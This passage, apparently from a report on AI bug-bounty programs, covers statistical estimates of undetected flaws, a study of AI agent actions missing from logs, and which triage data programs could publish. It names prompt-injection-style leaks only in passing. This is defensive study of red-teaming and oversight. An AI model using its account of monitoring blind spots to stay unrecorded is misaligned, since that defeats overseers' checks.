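More teams help somewhat. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. With several teams, a program can use methods that allow for differences between flaws, which *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists among the most effective in software engineering. One of them, Chao's estimator, adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of flaws found, where f₁ is the number found by exactly one team and f₂ the number found by exactly two. Four teams in the example would find about 67 flaws, and Chao's estimate would be about 80, which is better than 62 but still 20 too low.

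Users can't tell from the result alone when an estimate has failed. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions went unrecorded. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one source of evidence couldn't detect. The 95% interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials, although it was barely wider than before. Imprecise matching between logs also caused failures. Flaws are harder to match than log entries, because staff have to decide whether two different prompts that leak the same address book count as one flaw or two.

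For accidental failures, a program could estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure, without counting hidden flaws. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often testers check it. This approach needs sessions that represent ordinary use, so bounty reports can't supply the data. It also doesn't cover attackers, who deliberately choose unusual inputs.

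### What a program would have to publish

Outsiders can't run most of these tests without the program's help. The next table shows which point of selection each test reveals most about: the search for flaws, the decision to submit a report, or triage. Incidents and planted flaws can reflect all three, but they are especially useful for showing what researchers missed.

| Test | Point of selection | Data to publish |
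|---|---|---|
| Re-examined rejections | Triage | Rejections by reason; how staff drew the sample; attempts per report; real flaws found, by kind |
| Planted flaws | Search | Success rate of each flaw, released afterward; how many people triggered, reported and got credit for it |
| Before and after a rule change | Submission | Monthly submissions and accepted findings, by kind; dates of all changes to proof, scope, rewards and triage |
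| Real incidents | Search | Incidents within scope, by kind; whether an earlier report had described the same flaw |
| Overlap between teams | Search | Each team's tools and number of confirmed flaws; the number shared; the rule for matching them |

Most of these data are counts, which a program could publish without describing any unfixed flaw. Small programs may have too few intermittent reports to analyze alone, but a platform such as HackerOne could combine figures from many clients.

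Triagers would first have to give "could not reproduce" its own label, separate from "false" and "already known", and record the success rate the reporter claimed and the number of attempts staff made. Without the number of attempts, nobody can later tell whether an attack failed three times or forty.
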